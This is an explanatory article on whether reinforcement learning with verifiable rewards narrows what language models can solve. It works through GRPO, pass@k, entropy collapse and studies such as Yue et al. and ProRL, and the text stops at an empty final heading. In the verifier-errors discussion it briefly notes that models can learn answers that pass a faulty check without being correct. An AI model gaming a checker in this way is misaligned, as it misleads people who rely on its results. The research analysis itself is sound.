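# Does reinforcement learning on checkable tasks narrow how language models reason?

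## How models are trained on checkable tasks, and how breadth is measured

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on problems whose answers a program can check. The model attempts a problem several times, a checker marks each attempt right or wrong, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts like the right ones more likely, so nobody has to write out solutions for the model to learn from. According to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, the name comes from the training recipe of Tülu 3, and most open reasoning models now rely on the method. Its best-known early success was DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the model's average accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6%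 to 77.9% during training.

Doubts about what such gains consist of predate that model. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced the algorithm behind most of this training, compared a model before and after reinforcement learning. After training, a majority vote among K attempts was right more often, but the chance that at least one of the K attempts was right did not improve. The DeepSeek team inferred that training had made the model produce correct answers already within its reach more dependably, without adding to its fundamental abilities. They also suspected that their set-up contributed to this result, because it drew its questions from an earlier stage of training and used a plain sampling method. It remains an open question whether reinforcement learning on checkable tasks generally makes a model more reliable but narrows how it reasons.

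### One training step

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. It then picks one at random according to those probabilities, so its attempts at the same problem can differ. A complete attempt is called a rollout, and the reasoning text before the final answer is called the chain of thought. "Base model" here means the model before the RLVR in question, even if earlier training had already taught it to follow instructions.

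Each training step starts by sampling rollouts from the model. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a step used 32 questions with 16 rollouts each, for a total of 512. Each rollout could be up to 32,768 tokens long (65,536 late in the run). It is common to use fewer rollouts per question. For example, the experiments in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) used 8 rollouts for each of 120 prompts.

Next, the verifier determines which rollouts earn a reward. In mathematics, the model puts its final answer in a fixed place, such as a box, and a rule compares it with the answer key. In programming, the verifier runs the code against test cases. DeepSeek-R1-Zero also earned a reward for putting its reasoning between prescribed tags, but no part of the reward depended on the quality of that reasoning. For tasks without an answer key, developers now often use a model as the judge. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes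 using simple rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify, and a judging model with a written rubric for the rest.

The algorithm then has to turn rewards into changes of the model. Older methods trained a second network to estimate how well the model should be expected to do on a problem, and rewarded it for doing better. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the method from *DeepSeekMath*, does without the second network and compares each rollout with the others on the same problem. The resulting score is the advantage:

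advantage of a rollout = (its reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If one rollout in a group of 8 is right and earns 1, while the other seven earn 0, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875), or about 0.331. The successful rollout gets an advantage of 0.875 / 0.331, about +2.65, and each failure gets −0.125 / 0.331, about −0.38. The update then raises the probability of the tokens in the successful rollout and lowers that of the tokens in the failures, in proportion to these advantages. Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, so a pointless detour in the successful rollout gets as much credit as the step that solved the problem. A clip usually limits how much a single update can gain by changing a token's probability, and an optional penalty discourages the model from drifting away from a reference copy.

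*OR Else* (2026) points out that the exact figures depend on conventions. The other common formula for the standard deviation divides by 7 instead of 8, and gives +2.47 and −0.35 for the same group. Under either formula, successes get a stronger push when they are rarer. With division by 8, each success gets +1 if four of eight rollouts succeed. If seven succeed, each success gets +0.38 and the failure gets −2.65.

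Some researchers regard this scaling as a flaw. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all rollouts fail or nearly all succeed. A variant named Dr. GRPO omits the division. According to the same book, this puts less weight on questions with a few right answers among many wrong ones, which may be the questions with the most to learn from.

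If all eight rollouts fail, every reward is 0 and so is the mean. Each advantage is then 0, because its numerator is 0 and a small constant keeps the denominator above 0. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that every term in the reward-driven part of the update is therefore multiplied by 0, so the problem contributes nothing to that part. The same is true when every rollout succeeds. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, filters out both kinds of group.

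Hard problems usually provide no training signal because every attempt fails. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time will fail eight times in a row about 85% of the time. At a success rate of one in a thousand, the figure is over 99%. RLVR can therefore directly reinforce only what the model already produces occasionally. It could still make new problems solvable, since the model uses the same parameters for all problems, and practice on one may help with another.

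RLVR is also rarely the last stage of a commercial model's training. DeepSeek trained more than ten specialist models for DeepSeek-V4, using GRPO in the reinforcement learning stage, and then trained a single model to match their outputs, a technique called distillation. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes the sequence of supervised fine-tuning (imitation of example answers), reinforcement learning and distillation as the standard paradigm, and attributes essentially all of that release's gains to larger, more varied and more verifiable sets of tasks. Comparing a released model with a distant ancestor therefore mixes the effects of several changes. Experiments that compare one model immediately before and after RLVR isolate its effect better.

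### Counting solved problems with pass@k

The usual yardstick in those experiments is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k rollouts is judged correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent try, all k tries fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and the score on a benchmark is the average over its problems. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. It is also what RLVR maximises, because with rewards of 0 and 1 the average reward on a problem is simply p. With k in the hundreds, pass@k becomes a measure of problem coverage, the share of a problem set that the model solves at least once when it has many tries. The two can lie far apart. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, tested OpenAI's early programming model Codex on 164 short tasks, and it solved 28.8% of them with one sample per task but 70.2%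 with a hundred.

Nobody knows p exactly, so it has to come from a sample, and the obvious shortcut of putting the measured success rate into the formula gives a biased result. Codex's developers instead generated n rollouts per problem, with n at least as large as k, counted the c correct ones, and computed

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible k-sized selections that contain no correct rollout. Suppose one of four rollouts is right and k is 2. There are six possible pairs and three of them miss the right answer, so the estimate is 0.5. The shortcut would give 1 − 0.75², or 0.44. In any single case either number may be off, but over many repetitions the first averages out to the true pass@k and the second comes out too low.

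Pass@k scores also depend on sampling settings such as temperature, which controls how random the model's outputs are. For one mid-sized version of Codex, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 but 0.8 for pass@100, because a more varied set of tries is more likely to contain a correct one.

The dispute over narrowing began with curves for base and trained models that cross. Two problems are enough to produce a crossing. For example, the base model might solve the first problem with probability 0.05 and the second with probability 0.02, and training might change these probabilities to 0.9 and 0.

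| Tries (k) | Base model, average pass@k | Trained model, average pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.035 | 0.45 |
| 8 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 21 | 0.503 | 0.50 |
| 64 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| 256 | 0.997 | 0.50 |

With one try, the trained model scores nearly thirteen times as high as the base model. From the 21st try on, the base model is ahead, and with 256 tries it almost always solves both problems, while the trained model still solves only one. The central finding of *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is that such crossings also occur on real benchmarks.

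The drop in the example is so large because the trained model never solves the second problem. If it solved that problem with probability 0.01, half the base model's rate, its average pass@256 would be 0.96 and the loss would hardly show. With probability 0.001, the average would be 0.61. So a measured fall in pass@256 means that success rates on some problems have fallen to roughly one in a few hundred or lower, but it doesn't show whether the model has lost the solutions entirely or still finds them very rarely. The difference hardly matters to a user who will never sample a model 256 times, but it matters for the claim that training destroys abilities.

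### Policy entropy

In reinforcement learning, the policy is whatever chooses the next action. Here, the policy is the language model, and each action is choosing the next token. Its entropy at one position is −Σ π(a) log π(a), where π(a) is the probability of token a and the sum runs over the vocabulary. Entropy is zero if one token has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads more evenly across tokens. With natural logarithms, an even choice between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69, and a 93-to-7 split has about 0.25. Policy entropy is the average of this entropy over all positions in a model's responses.

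Policy entropy often falls sharply during RLVR, a pattern called entropy collapse. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes this as probability concentrating on a small subset of tokens. In *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with GRPO. Its policy entropy started at about 0.25, dropped sharply within 50 steps and soon approached zero. They attribute the collapse to updates that lower entropy outweighing those that raise it.

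Entropy is easy to track, and many studies treat it as a warning sign of lost variety, but it is an indirect one. A model can have high entropy because it phrases a single method in a hundred ways, or entropy close to zero even though it could take either of two methods at one point in a thousand-token solution.

### When the verifier is wrong

Everything above assumes that the verifier marks answers correctly, but it can make two kinds of error. It can reward a wrong answer (a false positive) or reject a right one (a false negative). For instance, a checker that compares strings of characters rejects "0.5" when the key has "1/2". The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that are rewarded, and the false negative rate is the share of right answers that are rejected. Gupta and Joshi cite measurements on MATH-500, a standard set of competition problems, where a rule-based checker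 had a false negative rate of 10.4% and no false positives, while a language model acting as judge had a false negative rate of 16.2% and a false positive rate of 33.6%.

GRPO amplifies a verifier's wrong verdicts as well as its correct ones. If the verifier wrongly accepts one rollout out of eight and rejects the rest, that wrong answer receives an advantage of +2.65. If it wrongly rejects one rollout and accepts the other seven, a correct solution receives −2.65. These mistakes may not average out over time, because, as *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) notes, a weak set of tests passes the same faulty program every time it appears. The paper cites an audit of two public programming benchmarks in which 25–28.5% of the audited tasks accepted at least one wrong solution.

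A rollout may reach the right number through invalid steps. Rewarding it is a verifier error if the aim is sound reasoning, but not if the aim is only a correct final answer. Most verifiers for mathematics check only the answer, so pass@k computed with them also counts such rollouts as successes.

### Three things called breadth

Researchers who write that RLVR narrows or broadens a model may mean any of three quantities, and they often use evidence about one as evidence about another.

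Problem coverage, which large-k pass@k measures, is the first. It concerns a set of problems, and a single correct rollout per problem is enough.

A second kind of breadth is the variety of correct solutions a model produces for one problem. Measuring it requires a rule for when two solutions count as different. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) introduces ModeBench, a benchmark whose verifier checks both whether solutions are correct and whether they count as different. In the paper, a solution mode is a class of equivalent correct solutions. Different modes in the algebra tasks are different routes to the same answer. In graph colouring, where a model must colour a network so that no two linked points match, they are different valid colourings.

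One way to score variety is solution coverage, the share of a problem's distinct correct solutions that appear in a given number of rollouts. But a model that is right more often will tend to produce more of them, even if its correct answers have become less evenly divided among the modes. d'Aliberti and colleagues therefore prefer the probability that two correct rollouts differ in mode, which is 1 − Σ q², where q is each mode's share of the correct answers. With six equally likely colourings, this probability is 0.83. With one colouring at 95% and the other five at 1% each, it is about 0.10, although all six still occur.

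A model can have perfect problem coverage and still show almost no variety in this sense. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol answered 128 graph-colouring problems eight times each. All 1,024 answers were valid, but the eight answers to a problem contained only 1.16 different colourings on average. There is no measurement of the model from before RLVR, so the result shows that its answers are concentrated but not that RLVR caused the concentration.

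The third quantity is how long a model searches within a single rollout before it commits to an answer. On this measure, RLVR was initially known for broadening reasoning. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses grew steadily longer during training, and *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the model checked earlier steps and explored alternatives more. Developers can also control the length. For example, DeepSeek-V4 has three modes of reasoning effort, which were trained with different length penalties and context windows. Length is a crude proxy for breadth, though, because a model can fill a long chain of thought by trying five approaches or by rechecking one approach five times.

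A model can search longer within each rollout while its rollouts become less varied. For example, it might learn to try the same three approaches in the same order on every attempt. Each rollout would then contain more exploration than before, but a hundred rollouts would cover hardly any more approaches than one.

### Four views

There are four views of the evidence, and some of them are compatible. The first, from Yue and colleagues, is that RLVR only shifts probability towards answers the base model could already produce, and that the model loses some rarer solutions as a result. The second is that training can enable a model to solve new problems, but falling averages hide this. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, found that some problems went from no success in 256 tries to solvable during ordinary RLVR, though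 more went the other way. The third is that narrowing is real but can be fixed, because, as d'Aliberti and colleagues argue, the reward does not favour one correct solution over another and the concentration comes from how the optimiser works. The fourth is that verifier errors are to blame. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) derives conditions under which reward rises while correctness falls, so that a model learns answers that pass the check without being correct.

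## The view that training narrows what a model can solve

This view combines two claims. The first is that after RLVR, a model solves only problems that its base model could already solve with enough tries. The second is that the trained model no longer solves some problems that the base model could. The first claim could be true without the second, and some of the evidence supports only one of them. Yue and colleagues argued for both in April 2025.

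### Crossing curves in mathematics, code and vision

For mathematics, Yue and colleagues mainly used Alibaba's Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, plus Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8B. They compared each base model with a version that the SimpleRLZoo project had trained directly from it by GRPO, rewarding only correct answers. The training problems came from GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). The test problems came from GSM8K, MATH500, Minerva, OlympiadBench, AMC 2023 and AIME 2024.

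All models sampled responses of up to 16,384 tokens at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95, which limits each choice to the most likely tokens that together hold 95% of the probability. Each model generated 128 responses per problem on most of the larger benchmarks and 1,024 on AIME and AMC. The prompts contained no worked examples, which if anything put the base models at a disadvantage, because they often format answers badly without them.

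The trained models were ahead at k = 1 on every benchmark, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of tries and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of 272 quantitative science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128, or roughly 24 problems. Base models also eventually overtook Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, two models with stronger training recipes. On AIME 2024, the base model passed the trained model even though the trained model started nearly 30 points ahead.

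The curves for programming were similar. The main test used CodeR1-Zero, a 7-billion-parameter model that its developers trained for 832 steps on 12,000 programming problems. For visual reasoning, the team tested a 7-billion-parameter model trained on geometry problems with diagrams, using two benchmarks from which they had removed the multiple-choice questions. The base model again had broader coverage. The programming results are stronger evidence than results from problems with numerical answers, because a model can sometimes guess a number but is very unlikely to write a program that passes every test by luck.

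Lists of the problems each model solved show the change more directly. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a stretch of about 50 problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the trained model lost four problems and gained one. Some of these changes are surely due to chance, since a model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries on average has only a 64% chance of solving it in 1,024 tries. But chance alone should produce about as many gains as losses.

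### Are the trained model's solutions already in the base model?

Two models can solve the same problem in different ways, so Yue and colleagues also tested whether the trained model's reasoning was likely under the base model. They used perplexity, which for a response of T tokens is

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ log P(token t | problem, earlier tokens))

A perplexity of 1 means the model would have predicted every token with certainty, and higher values mean the text is less expected. For each of two AIME 2024 problems, the team sampled 16 responses from the base model and 16 from the trained model, then computed the perplexity of all the responses under the base model. The trained model's responses fell in the lower part of the range for the base model's responses, so they resembled what the base model was already most likely to write.

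This is weaker evidence than the curves because it covers only two problems, and because perplexity averages over all tokens, which can hide a single decisive idea. In a 1,000-token solution, one step with a probability of one in a million raises perplexity by only about 1.4%. The test shows that most of the trained model's text is ordinary for the base model, but not that every important step is.

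### Six algorithms, and what longer training does

To test whether the narrowing came from a particular algorithm, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with six algorithms under the same conditions. They trained on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level problems, and kept 821 others for testing. Each training step used 128 problems, with 8 rollouts per problem. The table gives scores on the test problems, including scores from later stages of the GRPO run.

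| Model | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| ReMax | 23.8 | 67.5 |
| DAPO | 26.5 | 67.0 |
| PPO | 26.8 | 69.2 |
| Reinforce++ | 28.0 | 69.7 |
| RLOO | 28.1 | 69.2 |
| GRPO, 150 steps | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| GRPO, 300 steps | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| GRPO, 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 |

All six algorithms more than doubled pass@1, but none moved pass@256 far from the base model's score, and three ended slightly above it. These results fit the idea of a ceiling much better than the idea of a loss. The trained models' pass@1 is still more than 40 points below that ceiling, the base model's pass@256.

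The loss appears as training continues. After 450 steps of GRPO, pass@256 was 5.2 points below the base model's, a difference of about 43 problems. The last 150 steps raised pass@1 on the test problems by only 1.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 2.7 points. On the training problems, the same steps raised pass@1 from 33.6% to 42.5%. This pattern is consistent with the counterargument in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that overtraining causes the loss.

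The team also tried three simple remedies. Raising the number of rollouts per problem from 8 to 32 helped a little at large k, but the base model still scored higher. Adding a penalty for drifting from the base model left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much worse. The team then raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its output entropy matched the base model's. Its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's, so low entropy explains only part of the gap.

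### The contrast with distillation

Distillation gave a different result. DeepSeek trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B to imitate reasoning written by the far larger DeepSeek-R1. Yue and colleagues found that the resulting model's pass@k was well above the base model's at every k. Oat-Zero-7B was trained from the same Qwen model with RLVR, and the base model overtook it as k increased.

Distillation and RLVR differ in where the training text comes from. Distillation raises the probability of every token in the teacher's solution, however unlikely the student was to write it, while RLVR can reinforce a solution only after the student produces it. The result also shows that a 7-billion-parameter network can have broader abilities than the base model displays, so size alone does not explain the limit.

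The comparison is uneven, though, because the distilled model learns from a stronger model's worked solutions, while the RLVR model is told only whether its answers are correct. The stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, also owed its reasoning partly to reinforcement learning. The comparison therefore shows that a small model can learn reasoning from a larger one that it would not find alone, but leaves open whether reinforcement learning could have produced that reasoning in the larger model.

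*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar contrast between two versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one trained by supervised fine-tuning and the other by reinforcement learning with DAPO. On Minerva, the DAPO version scored higher with one try, 40.8% to 36.0%, but the fine-tuned version scored higher with 256 tries, 66.9% to 55.2%. The fine-tuned version also led at 256 tries on three of the other four benchmarks, but not on AIME 2024.

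### What is never sampled cannot be reinforced

Wu and colleagues state the ceiling as a theorem about a model's support, the set of correct responses to a problem that the model gives with probability above zero. RLVR is on-policy, meaning that the model learns from its own samples, so a response that never occurs can never be rewarded. The trained model's support must therefore lie within the base model's. As a corollary, the trained model's pass@k cannot exceed the base model's as k grows without limit.

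Strictly, the argument applies only to responses with a probability of exactly zero, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that language models have none. The softmax function, which turns a network's outputs into probabilities, gives every token a positive probability, so every possible response has one too. (Top-p sampling sets some to zero, but the cut-off moves when the parameters change.) With unlimited tries, even a model that picked tokens uniformly at random would eventually write a correct solution. Pass@k therefore tends to 1 for both models as k grows, and the theorem doesn't rule out any solution.

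The useful version replaces zero with a small threshold, such as one in 10,000. Solutions below it will probably never turn up during training. For these, Wu and colleagues derive an upper bound on the probability after the next update:

γ + (1 − γ) · e^β · (τ + √(2δ))

Here γ is the share of deliberate exploration, β is the strength of the reward's influence, τ is the threshold, and δ is a limit on how far the model has already moved from the base model. That movement is expressed as KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

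This bound is too loose to settle the question. Even with no exploration, it guarantees that a rare solution's probability stays below 1% only if δ is under 0.00005. Raising the success rate on a single problem from 5% to 90% requires a KL divergence of at least 2.3 on that problem, which makes the bound greater than 1, so it no longer limits the probability.

The ceiling is therefore an empirical claim when the number of tries is finite. Training can raise a rare solution's probability above the threshold in two ways. Practice on other problems can carry over, and small gains can build on each other because each step samples from the latest version of the model rather than the original.

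The same theory gives no support to the loss. If training maximised reward minus a KL penalty perfectly, the resulting distribution would be

π*(y | x) ∝ q(y | x) · exp(β · R(x, y))

where R is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. Every correct response to a problem gains by the same factor, so rare solutions become more likely along with common ones, and pass@k cannot fall at any k. Wu and colleagues prove this in a later version of their paper, whose subtitle changed from *Why RLVR May Not Escape Its Origin* to *Why RLVR May or May Not Escape Its Origin*.

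That version also contains a counterexample to their earlier theorem that RLVR can only lower the entropy of a model's responses. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 90% of the time and the right one 10%. If training makes the split even, entropy rises from 0.33 to 0.69. So if real training loses solutions, the cause must be something the ideal update leaves out.

### Counting gains and losses

In practice, trained models do lose some problems. Wu and colleagues compared released RLVR models with the models their training started from, on mathematics, science, programming, factual and language tasks. On most problems, the smaller models in the table below got 8,192 tries in mathematics and 2,048 in other subjects, and the two 14-billion-parameter models got half as many. A problem counts as "lost" if the earlier model solved it at least once and the trained model never did. If a model fails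 all 8,192 tries, its success rate is below about 0.04%, with 95% confidence.

| Trained model | Parameters | Solved by both | Gained | Lost | Share of earlier model's solved problems lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL | 1.5 billion | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 6.4% |
| AceReason | 7 billion | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 2.0% |
| Skywork-OR1 | 7 billion | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 3.1% |
| AceReason | 14 billion | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 0.9% |
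| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 14 billion | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 0.9% |

Losses outnumber gains in every row, as the narrowing view predicts, but the models kept at least 93% of what they could solve before training. The largest models lost the smallest share, though this is only suggestive because the 14-billion-parameter models were also tested on fewer benchmarks, with fewer tries.

The effects of training differ between tasks in Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles. On a task that involves evaluating power functions, ProRL raised accuracy on a single try from 46.5% to 62.4%. But its pass@k stayed at 90.1% from 8 tries to 1,024, while the earlier model reached 100% by the 32nd try. On colouring graphs with 20 points, the earlier model solved almost none of the puzzles in four tries and 90% in 4,096, while ProRL solved 88% on the first try. If the ceiling is what the earlier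 model can solve in many tries, the graph-colouring result is only sharpening, because that model could already find most of the solutions, but it is a new ability for anyone who can't run thousands of tries.

### Losses among rarely solved problems

Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, proposes that narrowing can arise because each training step uses only a few rollouts, a limit that the ideal update leaves out. On a problem that the base model rarely solves, most groups of rollouts contain no success and so give no training signal. Meanwhile, updates from easier problems change the shared parameters and make the model's usual approaches more likely. The rare correct approach may become so unlikely that it stops appearing before training has reinforced it even once.

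If this is right, losses should concentrate on problems that the base model solves rarely but not never. Zhou calls these boundary prompts and defines them by a success rate below 10% on one try and above 40% within 256 tries, which means a success rate of about 0.2% to 10% per try. Losses should be small on easy problems, because most groups contain correct rollouts, and on problems the base model could hardly ever solve to begin with.

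To test the prediction, Zhou trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO three times, for 1,000 updates each, and sorted 3,000 separate problems by the base model's success rate. On boundary prompts, pass@256 fell by 39 points on average, and the trained models no longer solved 654 problems that the base model had solved. Their entropy on these prompts was 19% of the base model's.

The proposed remedy, Per-Problem Base Anchoring, samples eight rollouts per problem from a frozen copy of the base model and repeats this check every 100 steps. If at least one of the eight is correct, the problem gets the normal GRPO update. If none is, the problem contributes only a penalty for moving away from the base model. The check is noisy, since a problem the base model solves in 5% of attempts passes only a third of the time. About 70% of problems failed the check and did not get the normal update.

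With anchoring, the number of lost boundary prompts fell from 654 to 91. On the Omni-MATH test problems, pass@1 was 29.0%, compared with 25.1% for ordinary GRPO, and pass@256 was 73.0%, compared with 68.3%. The base model's pass@256 was 69.1%. Some of the benefit may come from not training on hard problems. In a single run that left out the protected problems, pass@1 was 26.7% and pass@256 was 70.5%. A uniform penalty on all problems raised pass@256 to 70.3% but reduced pass@1 to 23.8%.

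The mechanism is plausible, but these numbers need independent replication. The study lists 654 losses among boundary prompts but only 201 among all prompts, which is impossible because the boundary prompts are a subset. Its scores for the base model and the first GRPO run also match those of Yue and colleagues to the decimal, on both benchmarks and at both 1 and 256 tries. Yet Yue's GRPO run lasted 150 steps with 128 problems each, while Zhou's lasted 1,000 steps with 256 each. Independent runs with such different settings would rarely agree so closely. Even if the numbers are right, pass@256 on the test set fell by only 0.8 points overall.

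### Newer and larger models

Other work from 2026 confirms the gain in reliability more consistently than the loss of coverage. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' report, describes a run in which pass@1 rose by 2.1 points and pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633, equivalent to one problem in a set of thirty. Cai and colleagues found that ordinary RLVR brought limited gains in pass@256 and sometimes lowered it, while a curriculum that adapted to the model's limits did better.

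*Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports that trained models had a clear lead over their base models in factual recall with up to 64 tries. The lead shrank as the number of tries approached 256, but the base models did not overtake them. The paper's explanation is that reinforcement learning mainly makes it easier to retrieve facts that were hard to access, rather than adding new ones.

Most of the evidence for narrowing comes from open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. In a talk at the machine learning conference NeurIPS 2025, Yue and colleagues presented a preliminary test of Magistral-Medium, a model from the French company Mistral that they described as close to the frontier in reasoning. They reported that their conclusion held for it too, but worded that conclusion more cautiously than in their paper. They said that trained models do not surpass their base models at large k,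 without saying that trained models solve fewer problems, and they limited the claim to current RLVR in the open-source community.

The talk also addressed the objection that reinforcement learning discovered new strategies in the board game Go. Yue and colleagues answer that language has far more possibilities, on the order of 10^10,000 compared with 10^768 for Go. A language model can find rewards among them only because its earlier training guides it towards sensible text. That training also keeps it close to what it has already learned, since most departures produce nonsense and receive no reward.

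Evidence from larger models is mixed. *LUMOS* (2026) compares RLVR with supervised fine-tuning and finds that RLVR's advantage shrinks considerably at 32 billion parameters. It suggests that RLVR builds real reasoning ability in smaller models but only improves sampling efficiency in larger ones. This evidence is indirect, because outperforming supervised fine-tuning does not show that RLVR outperforms the base model at large k.

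*KARL* (2026) reports evidence against this view. Its developers trained GLM 4.5 Air, a larger open model, to answer questions by searching through documents. Training raised the best score among k attempts at every k they tested. After three rounds of training, the model did better with two attempts than the original model did with sixteen. Sixteen attempts may be too few for the original model to overtake the trained one, since the base models tested by Yue and colleagues often needed tens or hundreds.

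*Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test, which applied RLVR directly to a base model with a trillion parameters. Tang and colleagues followed the approach of Yue's team but allowed 1,024 tries per problem. Pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. They conclude that a discovery phase comes before a longer sharpening phase. The plateau fits the idea that RLVR mostly makes a model more reliable, but the early rise contradicts the claim that the base model fixes a ceiling on what can be solved in that number of tries. Overall coverage did not fall below its starting level, although gains on some problems could have offset losses on others.

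## The view that training can extend what a model solves

Much of the evidence that RLVR cannot extend what a model solves comes from runs of a few hundred steps on one kind of task. Defenders of RLVR argue that these runs show the limits of a particular training recipe, and that longer training on more varied tasks lets models solve new problems. They add that pass@256 measures a net change, so it can fall even when a model has learned to solve some new problems, if it has lost the ability to solve a larger number of others.

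### ProRL: longer training on more kinds of task

The best-known attempt to extend what a model can solve is ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), which researchers at the chipmaker NVIDIA presented in May 2025. They started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had learned to write long chains of thought by imitating DeepSeek-R1. The first version of ProRL trained for 2,000 steps and the second for 3,000, according to NVIDIA's *Scaling LLM Reinforcement Learning with Prolonged Training Using ProRL v2*.

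The training tasks in *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) came from five domains: 40,000 mathematics problems, 24,000 programming problems, 25,000 science questions, 37,000 logic puzzles and 10,000 exercises in following instructions. In programming, the reward was the share of test cases that a solution passed, and puzzles could also earn partial credit. Partial credit matters for hard problems because rollouts can earn different rewards even when none of them fully solves the problem, and the model can learn from those differences.

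Long runs tend to stall or become unstable, so ProRL slightly penalises the model for drifting away from a reference copy of itself. As the model drifts further, the penalty grows until it dominates the updates and learning slows. To prevent this, the developers periodically replaced the reference copy with the current model, and drift was then measured from the new copy. The run in *Scaling Up RL* had eight stages, and at a reset the team also restarted the optimiser, the component that turns training signals into parameter changes. When the team prolonged the first stage instead, scores on a programming benchmark dropped sharply, and a reset allowed progress to resume. In the second version of ProRL, the team reset the reference copy every 200 to 500 steps and did not restart the optimiser.

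After training, first-try accuracy rose by 14.7 points in mathematics, 13.9 in programming, 25.1 in science and 54.8 on logic puzzles. NVIDIA makes a stronger claim about whether training extends what a model can solve. It says that on some tasks the base model failed no matter how many times it tried, while the trained model succeeded at a high rate. The company also reports that the trained model's wording overlaps less with pretraining data, and takes this as a sign of originality. This is weak evidence, because rephrasing an old method would also reduce the overlap.

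### Testing the puzzles again

Part of the gain on puzzles came from learning the answer format. The base model was supposed to put its answers between special tags, but it kept putting them in a box, as it had learned to do in mathematics, so it scored badly even on simple arithmetic. A model may therefore score zero on a puzzle it can solve, however many tries it gets, because the checker rejects its format every time.

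Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison with clearer instructions, more lenient reading of answers and up to 16,384 tries per puzzle. Of the 15 puzzle tasks they plotted, the base model eventually caught up with ProRL on nine and overtook it on three. In a task about counting animals' legs, for example, ProRL solved 28% of the puzzles on the first try and the base model 4%, but after 1,024 tries the base model had solved 40% and ProRL 30%.

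ProRL kept its lead on the remaining three tasks: transforming rows of digits by a hidden rule, boxnet, whose answers need a strict data format, and colouring graphs with 20 points. The base model still succeeded occasionally on these tasks, and more often as the number of tries grew, so the claim that it fails however many tries it gets does not hold. But the practical gain is large. On the graph puzzles, as the previous section reported, ProRL did about as well in one try as the base model did in 4,096.

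One explanation, from Wu and colleagues, is that training makes the parts of a solution more reliable. Suppose a puzzle takes 20 correct steps. A model that gets each step right 70% of the time will solve the whole puzzle about once in 1,250 tries. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 99%, it will solve the puzzle 82% of the time. The base model could already do each step more often than not, but anyone who samples it a hundred times will probably conclude that it can't solve the puzzle. Sharpening the individual steps can therefore look like a new ability to solve the whole problem, and I see no reason it can't be both.

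Outside Reasoning Gym, the puzzle collection on which NVIDIA's case is strongest, the longer run did not increase the number of problems solved at least once. Both versions of ProRL solved 2,436 of these benchmark problems, compared with 2,563 for the base model. The second version solved 48 problems that the base model did not and failed 175 that the base model solved, slightly more of each than the first version.

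Of the 48 gains, 39 were outside mathematics, which fits the argument of ProRL's defenders that training adds most where the base model had little practice. Results for a small model, OLMo-2-0425-1B, also fit this argument. In mathematics, 10% of the problems that the trained model solved were ones its base model had not solved in 256 tries, compared with at most 2% for the larger models that Wu and colleagues tested. Even so, the trained model gained only 83 problems while losing 104 that its base model had solved.

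### More rollouts after the plateau

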